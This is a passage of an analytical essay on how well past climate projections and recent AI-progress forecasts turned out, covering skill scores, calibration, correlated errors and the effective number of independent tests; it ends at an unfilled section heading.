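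Other accounts weigh the causes of the error differently. RealClimate (2009), a blog by climate scientists, estimated that Scenario B's forcing was only about 10% too high, and noted that the model eventually warmed by 4.2 °C when carbon dioxide doubled, somewhat above the usual estimate of about 3 °C. Cook, on the website Skeptical Science, calls this high sensitivity the main reason the projection was too warm. The disagreement is hard to settle without better estimates of past forcing.

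The overshoot looks smaller with newer data. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026, gives observed warming since 1984 as 0.23 °C per decade, compared with a projected 0.29 for Scenario B, 0.35 for Scenario A and 0.15 for Scenario C. Scenario B's rate is therefore about 26% too high. The overshoot may be smaller partly because this comparison starts in 1984, when Hansen's team ran the model, and uses one temperature record instead of five. The record warmth of 2023 and 2024 also raised the observed trend.

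The forcing correction is fair as a test of the physics, but it was no use to an engineer who wanted to know in 1988 how warm 2017 would be. The most plausible scenario projected about 50% more warming than actually happened.

Hansen's other scenarios would have helped her a little. Observed warming since 1984 lies between Scenarios B and C, so the range of his scenarios contained the outcome. But the highest warming rate in that range was more than twice the lowest, and he gave no probabilities for different parts of the range.

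Pielke made a similar distinction. He didn't blame Hansen for failing to predict energy use or policy, but he still thought it useful to record that the forecasts "ran hot". Both points seem right. For someone planning for 2050, the relevant record is the 10 out of 17 on the first test, because nobody can correct a forecast for future emissions until they have happened. AI forecasters who blamed a missed date on a chip shortage would need the same allowance, and their readers could refuse it because they couldn't have corrected for the shortage in advance.

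### Right answers from offsetting errors

Several of the 1970s projections were accurate partly because their errors cancelled out.

The oceans absorb heat slowly, so at any moment the surface has warmed less than it eventually will. The early models let the atmosphere reach its final temperature at once, which made their projections too warm for a given forcing. Most of them also underestimated the forcing, which made their projections too cool, because they counted only carbon dioxide and left out methane, CFCs and everything else.

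Mitchell's 1970 projection came close to the observed warming because two large errors offset each other. It has one of the highest scores on warming over time, 0.91, but only 0.41 on warming per unit of forcing. The second score implies that the model warmed roughly 60% too much for its forcing, but the forcing grew much too slowly, which offset nearly all of the excess. Scoring warming per unit of forcing therefore exposes projections that were right by luck, as well as allowing for bad guesses about emissions.

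Errors could cancel within the forcing as well. In the early 1970s John Sawyer of the UK's Met Office projected 0.6 °C of warming from 1969 to 2000, as Skeptical Science's *How well have climate models projected global warming?* recounts. He assumed that carbon dioxide would rise by 25%, but it rose by about 14%. The overestimate made up for the other greenhouse gases, which he had left out. Sawyer's projection had a skill score of 0.83 on both tests. Schmidt calls him the most accurate of the early modellers but describes that accuracy as "somewhat fortuitous".

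The geochemist Wallace Broecker published his projection in 1975 in *Climatic Change: Are We on the Brink of a Pronounced Global Warming?* He used a very simple model. *Wallace Broecker's amazing 1975 paper* (Appell, 2011) explains that he assumed that half of the carbon dioxide from human activity stays in the air, that fossil fuel use would grow by 3% a year after 1975, and that every 10% rise in carbon dioxide warms the world by 0.3 °C. The last assumption implies about 2.2 °C of warming if carbon dioxide doubles.

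Broecker also had to explain why the world hadn't warmed much yet. The chemistry of an ice core from northern Greenland seemed to show natural temperature cycles of 80 and 180 years. He extended these cycles forward and concluded that natural cooling had been hiding the effect of carbon dioxide and was about to turn into natural warming. Rapid warming began in 1976–1977, a year or two after his paper.

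In a 2017 retrospective, Broecker called his prediction "dumb luck". Cores from other parts of Greenland did not show the cycles, and he came to think that the first core had probably recorded a regional wind pattern over the North Atlantic instead of global temperature. He also realised that there had been little to explain, because the carbon dioxide added between 1959 and 1975 should have warmed the world by about 0.1 °C, while temperature could change by up to 0.3 °C from one year to the next.

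His verdict is a bit harsh on the carbon dioxide half of his forecast, which rested on sound physics and scored 0.72 on the second test, but he was right about the timing. Anyone who judged his method by its first ten years would have gained confidence in ice-core cycles that had nothing to do with global temperature.

### The IPCC's 1990 projection, warming patterns and Exxon

The IPCC's first report projected about 1.1 °C of warming between 1990 and 2030. David Frame and Dáithí Stone checked it at the halfway point. The Conversation's *20 years on, climate change projections have come true* reports that the projection implied about 0.55 °C by 2010 and that the world had warmed by about 0.39 °C.

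The IPCC projection was about 40% too high, so the title of dana1981 (2012), *Add Frame and Stone to the List of Papers Validating IPCC Warming Projections*, is generous. But natural variability can account for a gap of this size over 20 years. Frame and Stone took 587 stretches of 21 years from model runs with no outside influences and found that natural variability alone could move the temperature by about 0.19 °C either way. The observed warming was too large to be natural variability, but the record was too short to tell whether the IPCC's projected rate was right.

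Greenhouse gases had also risen about 20% more slowly than the IPCC assumed, partly because of the limits on CFCs and the collapse of the Soviet economy. Frame and Stone cautioned that they could not be certain the projection was accurate "for the right reasons". By 2017 the projection's skill was 0.63 on warming over time and 0.86 on warming per unit of forcing. The 1.1 °C of warming was projected for 2030.

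A single global average is easier to get right by luck than a map of regional warming. In *Assessing temperature pattern projections made in 1989*, Stouffer and Manabe (2017) compared their own maps of projected warming with observations, using the change from the 1961–1990 average to the 1991–2015 average. Both the projections and the observations showed more warming over land than over the oceans, the most warming in the far north, and very little around Antarctica. The Independent quotes them as finding the match "quite surprising".

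Cancelling errors in total forcing could not easily have produced that pattern. But Stouffer and Manabe made the comparison by eye. Carbon dioxide also rose much faster in the model run than in the real world, so they could check where the warming was strongest but not how many degrees each place had warmed.

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes scored the projections that Exxon's scientists had made or reported between 1977 and 2003. Between 63% and 83% were consistent with later observations, depending on the test, and their average skill was about 0.72. Exxon's scientists had no obvious motive to exaggerate warming, which makes it harder to attribute academic modellers' results to bias. However, some of Exxon's projections came from the same published science, so they were not an independent check on the physics.

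### How the projections compare with recent temperatures

Hausfather and colleagues scored the projections through 2017, and the years since then have been unusually warm. The global average temperature rose by nearly 0.3 °C from 2022 to 2023, about three times as much as a single year typically deviates from the trend. It rose further in 2024, to another record, and fell slightly in 2025. RealClimate's *Comparison Update 2024* (2025) called 2023 and 2024 "extraordinary".

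In December 2025 Hausfather compared recent temperatures with newer models in an article that Skeptical Science republished as *Comparing climate models with observations*. He used three rounds of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which research groups around the world run their models on the same scenarios. The latest round, CMIP6, includes some "hot models" that warm by more than 5 °C when carbon dioxide doubles, so he also tested that round without its most sensitive models.

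| Models | Run around | Average warming rate since 1970, against observations | Against recent warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP3 | 2004 | About right | Too slow; observed trends from about 2002–2004 onwards lie above the models' range |
| CMIP5 | 2011 | About 10% too fast | Too slow; the observed trend over 18 years lies above the range |
| CMIP6, all models | 2020 | About 25% too fast | About right |
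| CMIP6 without the hottest models | 2020 | About right | Somewhat slow, but observed trends lie within the range |

The comparison since 1970 makes the models look somewhat better at forecasting than they are, because their builders already knew most of those temperatures. CMIP3 used historical data up to 2000, CMIP5 up to 2005 and CMIP6 up to about 2015. Only the projections for later years are forecasts, and for those years CMIP3 and CMIP5 projected slower warming than was observed.

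How worrying this is depends on how much of the recent warming will last. Observed warming over the 15 years to 2025 was about 0.4 °C per decade, twice the earlier rate. Hausfather thinks natural variability probably explains part of it, since the period began with a strong La Niña and ended just after an El Niño. He puts the underlying, human-driven rate at about 0.27 °C per decade, which would fit the CMIP6 models if the hottest ones are excluded.

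He also compares the present with the supposed slowdown of 1998 to 2012. The gap between observations and the CMIP5 models is now larger than it was then, though in the opposite direction. The earlier gap mostly closed within a few years, and he thinks it is too early to know whether the current one will too.

Scientists disagree about what caused the jump in temperature in 2023–24. If El Niño and other natural variability caused most of it, temperatures should fall back towards the earlier trend, and the old projections will look about as accurate as they did in 2017. Another explanation is that international rules have cut the sulphur in ship fuel since 2020, which reduced the cooling from sulphate aerosols. In that case, the forcing changed in a way the modellers had not assumed, so their projections would be too cool on the first test but could still pass the second.

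The third possibility is that the climate is more sensitive than most models assume. Hansen himself argues for this, and also that the loss of aerosols has had a large effect. If he is right, the second test has made the projections look more accurate than they were, because estimates of past forcing that understated aerosol cooling would have made the real climate look less sensitive than it is. Better measurements of aerosols would help decide between these explanations, but the second test is hard to keep current. When the IPCC redrew the comparison for its 2021 report, in *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, it extended the temperatures to 2020 but the forcing only to 2017.

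Temperatures for 2026 may not settle the matter either, because an El Niño at the end of a short record would tilt the trend upwards. A climate research group's *Climate Data* page at Columbia University already includes projections of El Niño's near-term effect on global temperature.

### Why skill is easier to show than calibration

The old projections provide good evidence of skill at lead times of roughly 10 to 40 years. Most of them got the rate of warming about right, using models that ranged from a few equations to full simulations of air and ocean. The 17 projections provide less evidence than 17 independent tests would, because they share physics and were all tested on the same planet.

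The projections provide almost no evidence about calibration. Van Oldenborgh, Doblas-Reyes and colleagues point out in *Verification of regional model trends* that climate scientists usually present the future as scenarios "without probability information". Hausfather and colleagues used 95% intervals, but they calculated them decades later, so the intervals don't show how well calibrated the original forecasters were.

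In 1999, Myles Allen and colleagues used data from before 1996 to forecast that the decade to 2012 would be 0.25 °C warmer than the decade to 1996. Oxford Martin School's *It’s time we sorted out climate ‘blips’* reports that the forecast was accurate to within a few hundredths of a degree, despite the apparent slowdown in warming. Carbon Brief's *What does it mean when a climate model gets it right?* rightly warns against reading too much into one good match.

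Local forecasts partly get around this problem because they can be checked in many places. In 2006, two Finnish climate scientists used the CMIP3 models to estimate probability distributions for the change in temperature and rainfall from 1971–2000 to 2011–2020 at each point on a global grid. For southern Finland, they gave a 95% chance of warming, with a median change of 0.9 °C. Helsinki warmed by 1.6 °C, the 89th percentile of their forecast.

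If the forecasts were well calibrated, about 10% of outcomes should have fallen outside the 5th–95th percentile range. The actual share was 9% for annual temperature and about 20% for annual rainfall, although errors in the rainfall records may explain some of the excess.

The temperature result is the best evidence of calibration in this record, but it comes from lead times of only 5 to 14 years. Neighbouring places also tend to warm together, so the thousands of grid points count as far fewer independent tests. The forecasters were also lucky that their average projection of global warming matched the observed 0.62 °C, which affected the results across the whole map. The individual models they used ranged from 0.34 to 1.01 °C.

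## How AI forecasts with lead times of months to a few years turned out

Climate scientists waited up to 47 years to score their projections. Since 2021, AI forecasters have scored several rounds of forecasts with lead times of about a year. Some of those forecasts included probabilities or ranges, which allows a rough check of calibration as well as accuracy.

### The MATH and MMLU forecasts of 2021 and 2022

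In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. Two were MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two tested recognition of videos and of images altered to fool AI systems. About 60 to 70 people on the forecasting platform Hypermind gave full probability distributions, competing for $5,000 in prizes per benchmark.

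When the forecasts were made, the best MATH score was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, but it reached 50.3% in June 2022. The best MMLU score reached 67.5%, against a forecast of 57.1%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Progress was slightly faster than forecast on videos and slightly slower on altered images, but both results fell inside the ranges. If the forecasters had been well calibrated and the four outcomes independent, two or more would have fallen outside the ranges only about 5% of the time.

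Unlucky timing made the MATH forecast look worse. The 50.3% result came out on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. If it had appeared a day later, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked a little optimistic. Benchmark scores often jump when a new model comes out, so they are noisy over a single year. Still, the forecasters had not expected a score near 50% until 2025, so they were also wrong about the date by about three years.

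The prizes were small, and Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score for 2026, and neither problem applied to them. The score reached in June 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of their distribution for 2026.

Steinhardt guessed that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse, but they had not registered any forecasts. In July 2022 he registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and Steinhardt (2023), *AI forecasting two years in*, compares them with other people's. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark reached 69.6%, the 41st percentile of his distribution, and accuracy on MMLU reached 86.4%, the 66th percentile. The Metaculus crowd forecast did slightly better than his.

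The Hypermind forecasters did worst. The MATH result was within their range, but the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution. In July 2022 their median for MMLU was 72.5%, and Steinhardt said publicly that this looked too low, because combining the methods of two existing models would already give about 74.2%. The forecasters then had another month to change their forecasts. One participant wondered whether some of the forecasts were left over from the year before, which would explain why the group seemed to have learned so little. Steinhardt ranked the AI experts, and then the superforecasters, from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament below Metaculus and above Hypermind.

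He also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons, much as climate scientists check warming against forcing. He had written down the improvements he expected and thought they could easily add 14 points to the MATH score. By his count the score rose by 18 points, of which he attributed about 9 to a larger and better-designed model, 2 to more training data, and 8 to training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions. He subtracted 1 point for less specialised training in mathematics. He had foreseen most of these changes, but he forgot that new models would be trained on more data and that a new model could be worse in some respects. His breakdown is a guess because OpenAI published little about how it trained GPT-4, the model that achieved the score.

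Shortly after the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code scored 84.3% on MATH. Readers of Steinhardt's article disagreed about whether such a result should count, because human contestants may not use calculators.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI a year later. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the 421 participants' answers. AI Digest had recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter, so they were not a representative sample of experts. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

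The table lists the survey's numerical questions. Its skill column uses the same formula as for the climate projections, with "no change" as the baseline. The last column covers respondents who also gave a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 | 86.6% |
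| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 | 76.5% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 | 57.7% |
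| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −6.9 | 73.0% |

As a group, the respondents did well on the five benchmarks. Their median forecast was almost exact for two, too low for two and too high for one, so they showed no general lean towards optimism or pessimism. Their average skill on these questions was 0.69, the same as the average for the 17 climate projections. The match means little, because "no change" is a weak baseline for AI benchmarks, and some of these benchmarks, such as the less than two-month-old FrontierMath, had too little history for an extended trend to serve as the baseline instead.

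The accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and around 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The overall median matched the result almost exactly because it combined the two groups. OpenAI reported the 24% itself, while the final result came from Epoch AI's tests, which tend to give lower scores. Epoch AI's best score for o3 was 18.7%.

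Among the benchmarks, the forecast for Cybench was the furthest off. Many respondents thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test because doing so might attract scrutiny. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was only 7 points too high, but o3 had already reached 71.7%, so assuming no further progress would have been nearly as accurate. The outcome for OSWorld is harder to interpret because its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025.

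Respondents did much worse on revenue, partly because the starting value of $4.7 billion used a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. The three companies' true annualised revenue at the end of that year was probably about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew by a factor of about 4.8, to $30.4 billion. Even tripling the corrected starting value gives only $19.2 billion.

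Respondents did, however, overestimate the growth in public concern about AI, expecting it to rise several-fold when it rose only slightly. Predicting no change would have been much more accurate. The skill score exaggerates the failure, because the true change was so small that almost any other forecast would score badly against this no-change baseline.

Survey respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median was 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for AI acting autonomously, and OpenAI raised both ratings. It also raised its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for which the median was only 30%. A fourth question, on persuasion, couldn't be scored because OpenAI dropped the category. The Brier score for the other three medians is 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time, but three questions about one company's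 decisions are weak evidence about calibration.

Across all the questions, about 77% of the respondents' 80% ranges contained the outcome, close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasters. The share was about 81% for the benchmarks and 65% for revenue and public concern, so the ranges were about the right width where respondents had technical data to extrapolate and too narrow elsewhere.

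The 906 ranges cover only seven outcomes, so they are not independent tests. If revenue is far from what everyone expected, most people's ranges miss together. Fewer than 40% of those who answered each question gave a valid range, and those who did may be better calibrated than those who didn't. The figure for OSWorld may also predate a correction to the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%.

The median forecast and the forecast ranges are not always equally accurate. The median for FrontierMath was nearly exact, but almost a quarter of the ranges missed the result. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the ranges contained the result even though the median was too high.

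Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected them later. The first group's forecasts were slightly less accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance, so a year of results was not enough to tell which group understood short-term progress better.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her work on AI timelines, came third in the survey. Her scorecard on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, shows that even a top forecaster made large errors. She made her forecasts on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3, and overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She expected annualised revenue of about $17 billion, a little over half the true figure. At first she thought she had misread the question as asking for revenue over the whole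 year, but then realised she had probably multiplied the survey's starting value by too low a growth rate.

In January 2026 she published forecasts for the end of that year, this time with ranges from the 20th to the 80th percentile for the main numbers. She expected the best 50% task time horizon to rise from 4 hours 49 minutes to 24 hours (range 15 to about 40 hours). Her median for the three companies' annualised revenue was $110 billion ($60 billion to $300 billion), and her median for public concern was 2% (1% to 7%).

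By early March the time horizon forecast already looked too low to her. In August she checked ten other forecasts about what AI could do in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had given AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of five easier tasks and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones.

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status in August 2026 | Harder task (20%) | Status in August 2026 |
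|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Organising | Arrange a child's birthday party | Unclear | Arrange a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Not yet, but close | Make a short film good enough for a festival | Not done |
| Game design | Make a basic two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
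| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Disputed |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She had been too optimistic about benchmarks in 2025 and was now too pessimistic about capabilities, although the two sets of forecasts covered different things. She also noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

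Ten forecasts are too few to show much about Cotra's calibration. If 80% was exactly the right probability for each of the five easier tasks and the outcomes were independent, AI systems would still manage all five by December about a third of the time. The scoring also involves judgement. AI systems had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open mathematical questions, but several people told Cotra that the systems could not yet explain the work well enough to write the paper. She counts the forecast about the paper as beaten "in spirit". Two AI models that helped her with the scoring disagreed about whether AI could organise the party.

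### How the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and build superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Unlike the survey respondents, the writers described a single path. They gave no probabilities for its individual steps, so their calibration can't be measured, but they can compare AI's actual progress with the progress the scenario predicted.

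In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated a pace for each quantity. A pace of 1 means AI is progressing as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario, and a pace of 0.5 means it takes two years to cover what the scenario covers in one. The project combined the paces and concluded that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted speed. The 65% is a ratio of speeds and doesn't measure what share of the predictions came true.

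The result depended heavily on how they combined the paces of the 15 individual predictions, 7 of which were about computing power. Averaging within categories first, so that computing power did not dominate, gave between 58% and 66%. Without that step, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. They preferred the lower figures because they were most uncertain about how capable AI would become with a given amount of computing power, and the other categories measured this more directly. This choice is reasonable, but someone with no stake in the scenario might have chosen differently.

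The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. The result again depends on the scoring rules, because one of Anthropic's models had scored 80.2% by then when it could make several attempts at each problem and submit the most promising one.

Other predictions came closer. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, compared with the $18 billion predicted. A leading AI company reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted.

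The grade for METR's 80% task time horizon depends on which forecast is used. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the originally published graph. That graph contained an error, but it is the one a reader would have seen in April 2025.

The lowest score was for uplift, meaning how much AI tools speed up AI research. According to a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, the score was 17%, mainly because the graders had lowered their estimate of uplift at the start of 2025. When they wrote *AI 2027*, METR had not yet published a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. The graders later estimated that uplift had only reached about their original start-of-2025 figure by the end of the year. In replies to readers, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that this arguably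 made the grade too harsh, since uplift had grown during 2025.

They judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on pace, but some of these were easy to get right. For example, the description of how companies train AI models was already true when they published it. They also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but now think the lead was two months at most.

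Outsiders' verdicts on AI 2027 depended on when they looked and what they counted. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025), written three and a half months after the scenario came out, concluded that agents were progressing more slowly than the scenario predicted. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that the specific predictions for August 2025 came true in September. That check originally used a newer version of OSWorld than the scenario named, although its author thinks the two versions are interchangeable.

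In the summer of 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, with a working figure of 75%, up from 65%. AI progress may well have sped up, but the grading had also changed. The group dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, and the computing predictions for late 2025, because they were old. It also began to estimate uplift separately for public models and those used inside companies. Removing a slow item raises an average even if nothing else changes, so the rise does not cleanly measure acceleration.

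The group found new errors in its second grading. The worst concerned public attention to AI, though the group suspects it measured this with a poor survey question. In the scenario, the Chinese government merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign that this had happened.

### LEAP and other forecasts for the end of 2026

AI Digest recruits volunteers for each survey, so a better result one year could mean only that better forecasters took part. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) largely avoids this problem by putting successive rounds of questions to a standing panel. Researchers can compare its experts, superforecasters and members of the public on identical questions and see whether the same people improve as results come in.

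In April and May 2026 the LEAP panellists forecast METR's 80% task time horizon for the end of the year. As with dated milestones, a new model's result could show before the year ended that a forecast was too low, but not that it was too high. The 80% horizon is easier to score than the 50% horizon in Cotra's forecast because it is shorter. Cotra noted in January that METR would need new, longer tasks to measure even a 24-hour horizon accurately. Adding them would also change the test whose results people had been forecasting.

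AI Digest's survey for 2026 closed in January. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026), it covers benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion. It therefore roughly repeats two of the 2025 questions, those on revenue and public concern.

### Whether forecasters improved from round to round

The longest series of AI forecasts comes from the State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field that ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. By the report's own grading, 33 of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 did not (State of AI Report, 2026).

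| Year of prediction | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, counting partial hits as half | 44% | 75% | 69% | 50% | 61% | 60% | 60% | 45% |

Eight rounds of feedback produced no visible improvement. The predictions may have become harder, since the report's writers make new ones every year and try to avoid obvious ones. They also give no probabilities, so their calibration is unknown.

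Many of their failed predictions gave too early a date. In 2023 they predicted that within a year someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model, but it took longer than that. Up to the 2024 report, they did best on what AI companies would build and how people would adopt it, with a success rate of 75%, and worst on geopolitics and investment, at 38% each, though they made only four predictions in each of those two categories.

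Feedback helps so little partly because forecasters rarely get to try the same question again. AI systems soon score so highly on a benchmark that forecasters move on to a harder one. A forecaster who learned in 2022 that MATH scores could jump by more than 40 points in a year had to decide what this implied for FrontierMath, which has different problems.

Forecasters can also overcorrect after a surprise. After o3's sudden success on FrontierMath, survey respondents went from forecasting too low to forecasting somewhat too high. Epoch AI's reviewer overshot by more. In May 2025 he expected the best score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year and thought even 75% was not unreasonable, but the best score was 40.7%.

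The AI Futures Project has also revised its forecasts in both directions. Its staff pushed back their dates for advanced AI during 2025. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in early 2026. Forecasters should move in both directions if the evidence is mixed, but the 2025 revisions were a poor guide to the one in early 2026.

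Revenue and public concern are a better test of learning, because the questions stay almost the same from year to year. Cotra had expected revenue to grow nearly fourfold in 2025. She describes her 2026 forecast as roughly a fivefold increase, but her median of $110 billion is about 3.6 times the $30.5 billion she gives for December 2025, so it implies much the same growth as her forecast the year before. Her 2026 median for public concern was 2%, the same as the survey's median for 2025, which had been about three times too high. But the measured level had since risen to about 1%, so the same forecast may not be as far off for 2026.

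Her new range for revenue runs from $60 billion to $300 billion. That width seems sensible after a year in which more than 40% of the survey's 80% ranges missed the true figure. The range covers only the middle 60% of her distribution, so if she is well calibrated, there is a 40% chance that revenue will fall outside it.

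## How many independent tests a track record contains

Forecasts that come due in the same year tend to be wrong together, so a simple count of scored forecasts overstates the evidence. If AI companies have an unusually good year, a forecaster may make largely the same mistake in underestimating mathematics, programming and revenue.

The effective number of tests is the number of independent forecasts that would carry as much information as a set of correlated ones. Suppose someone makes *n* forecasts, each with an error of variance *σ*², and every pair of errors has correlation *ρ*. The variance of the average error is

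$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

If the errors were independent, it would be *σ*²/*n*. The effective number is the *n* that would give the same variance with independent errors:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

For 100 forecasts with *ρ* = 0.3, this is 100/30.7, or about 3.3.

| Forecasts | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.1 | *ρ* = 0.3 | *ρ* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
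| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Adding questions soon stops helping, because the effective number of independent tests cannot exceed 1/*ρ*. Averaging cancels the errors specific to each question but not the error that all the questions share.

Whether outcomes are independent matters a lot for calibration. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 70% chance, usually 61 to 79 of them will happen, but only if the outcomes are independent. If the outcomes have a correlation of 0.3, the typical gap between 70% and the actual share grows from about 5 percentage points to about 25, so as few as 45 or as many as 95 of the events could easily happen.

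Spreading forecasts over more years helps much more. The State of AI Report has graded 69 predictions over eight yearly rounds. If *ρ* were 0.3 within each round and the rounds were independent, those 69 predictions would be worth about 21 independent ones, far more than 100 predictions from a single year would be worth.

METR makes a similar allowance when it estimates task time horizons. Its roughly 230 tasks come from about 80 families of similar tasks, and it weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size (METR, 2026). Sixteen tasks from one family therefore count as much as four unrelated tasks, the same result the formula gives when *ρ* is 0.2.

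### AI questions that resolve in the same year

Errors in AI forecasts are correlated largely because a few new models set most of the top scores. The o3 model that produced the jump on FrontierMath also raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%. Versions of GPT-4 set both the MATH and MMLU scores that Steinhardt used to grade forecasts for 2023. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey are correlated, perhaps because the benchmarks partly measure one underlying capability.

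Correlated scores don't always produce correlated forecast errors, since a forecaster can correctly expect all five scores to rise. In 2025 the median forecasts for the benchmarks missed in different directions. This could mean that *ρ* was low, or that *ρ* was high but that year's models were about as good overall as people had expected. One year of results isn't enough to tell which, because it contains only one instance of the surprise that all five benchmarks share. The five benchmarks amount to 2.3 independent tests if *ρ* was 0.3, and 1.5 if it was 0.6.

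Recruiting more respondents doesn't add independent tests. If a new model does unexpectedly well on a hacking test, nearly all of the 421 people who forecast the score will have guessed too low.

A single year can still show which forecasters understand the differences between questions. If one forecaster expects hacking scores to rise faster than programming scores and another expects the reverse, fast overall progress in AI favours neither. But if one forecaster is more optimistic than the other about everything, a year of fast progress will make her look better on every question, so her lead is close to a single piece of evidence, however many questions it covers.

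### Seventeen projections of one planet

The 17 climate projections that Hausfather and colleagues scored came from 14 publications. Three came from a single model in Hansen's 1988 paper, and two more came from his 1981 paper. Many of the early models took their climate sensitivity from calculations for a single column of air, and the IPCC's first three reports used simple models tuned to match larger ones.

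The projections were also tested against much the same weather. Of the 17 periods over which they were scored, 16 include the years 1995 to 2000, and 11 end in 2017. The largest group of projections with no overlapping years has only two members, such as Mitchell's for 1970–2000 and the IPCC's for 2001–2017. An unusually warm decade would have made nearly all the projections look too cool.

The test that corrects for forcing has another source of shared error, because it uses the same estimates of past forcing for every projection. If those estimates understated aerosol cooling, for example, the error would distort all 17 results in the same direction.

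The value of *ρ* is hard to estimate here too. The 17 projections would be equivalent to 6.5 independent tests if *ρ* were 0.1, and to 1.9 if it were 0.5.

A few tests can still be strong evidence if each one is precise. Three decades of temperatures, for instance, are enough to reject a model that produces no warming. But the 14 successes out of 17 on the second test don't imply that the next model has an 82% chance of success. If the projections share an error that the tests can't detect, the next model may well have it too.

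### Why a record from one regime is a limited test

Even forecasts from different years can share errors if the same causes affected the outcomes in those years. A regime is a period in which the same causes drive an outcome in the same way, so one statistical relation holds throughout.

Suppose a forecaster extends the recent trend. While the causes of that trend stay the same, she will be about right every year, and her record will look better each year. When one of the causes changes, she will be wrong, and she could not have foreseen the error from her record. Ten good years are decent evidence that her method works while the causes stay the same, but they don't test how well it works when one changes. The sample size for that question is the number of such changes she has forecast through, which may be zero.

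Calculating the effective number of tests has the same limit. An analyst can estimate how strongly errors in different years of one regime are correlated, but not the size of an error that would appear only after the regime ends.

### AI trends that changed speed

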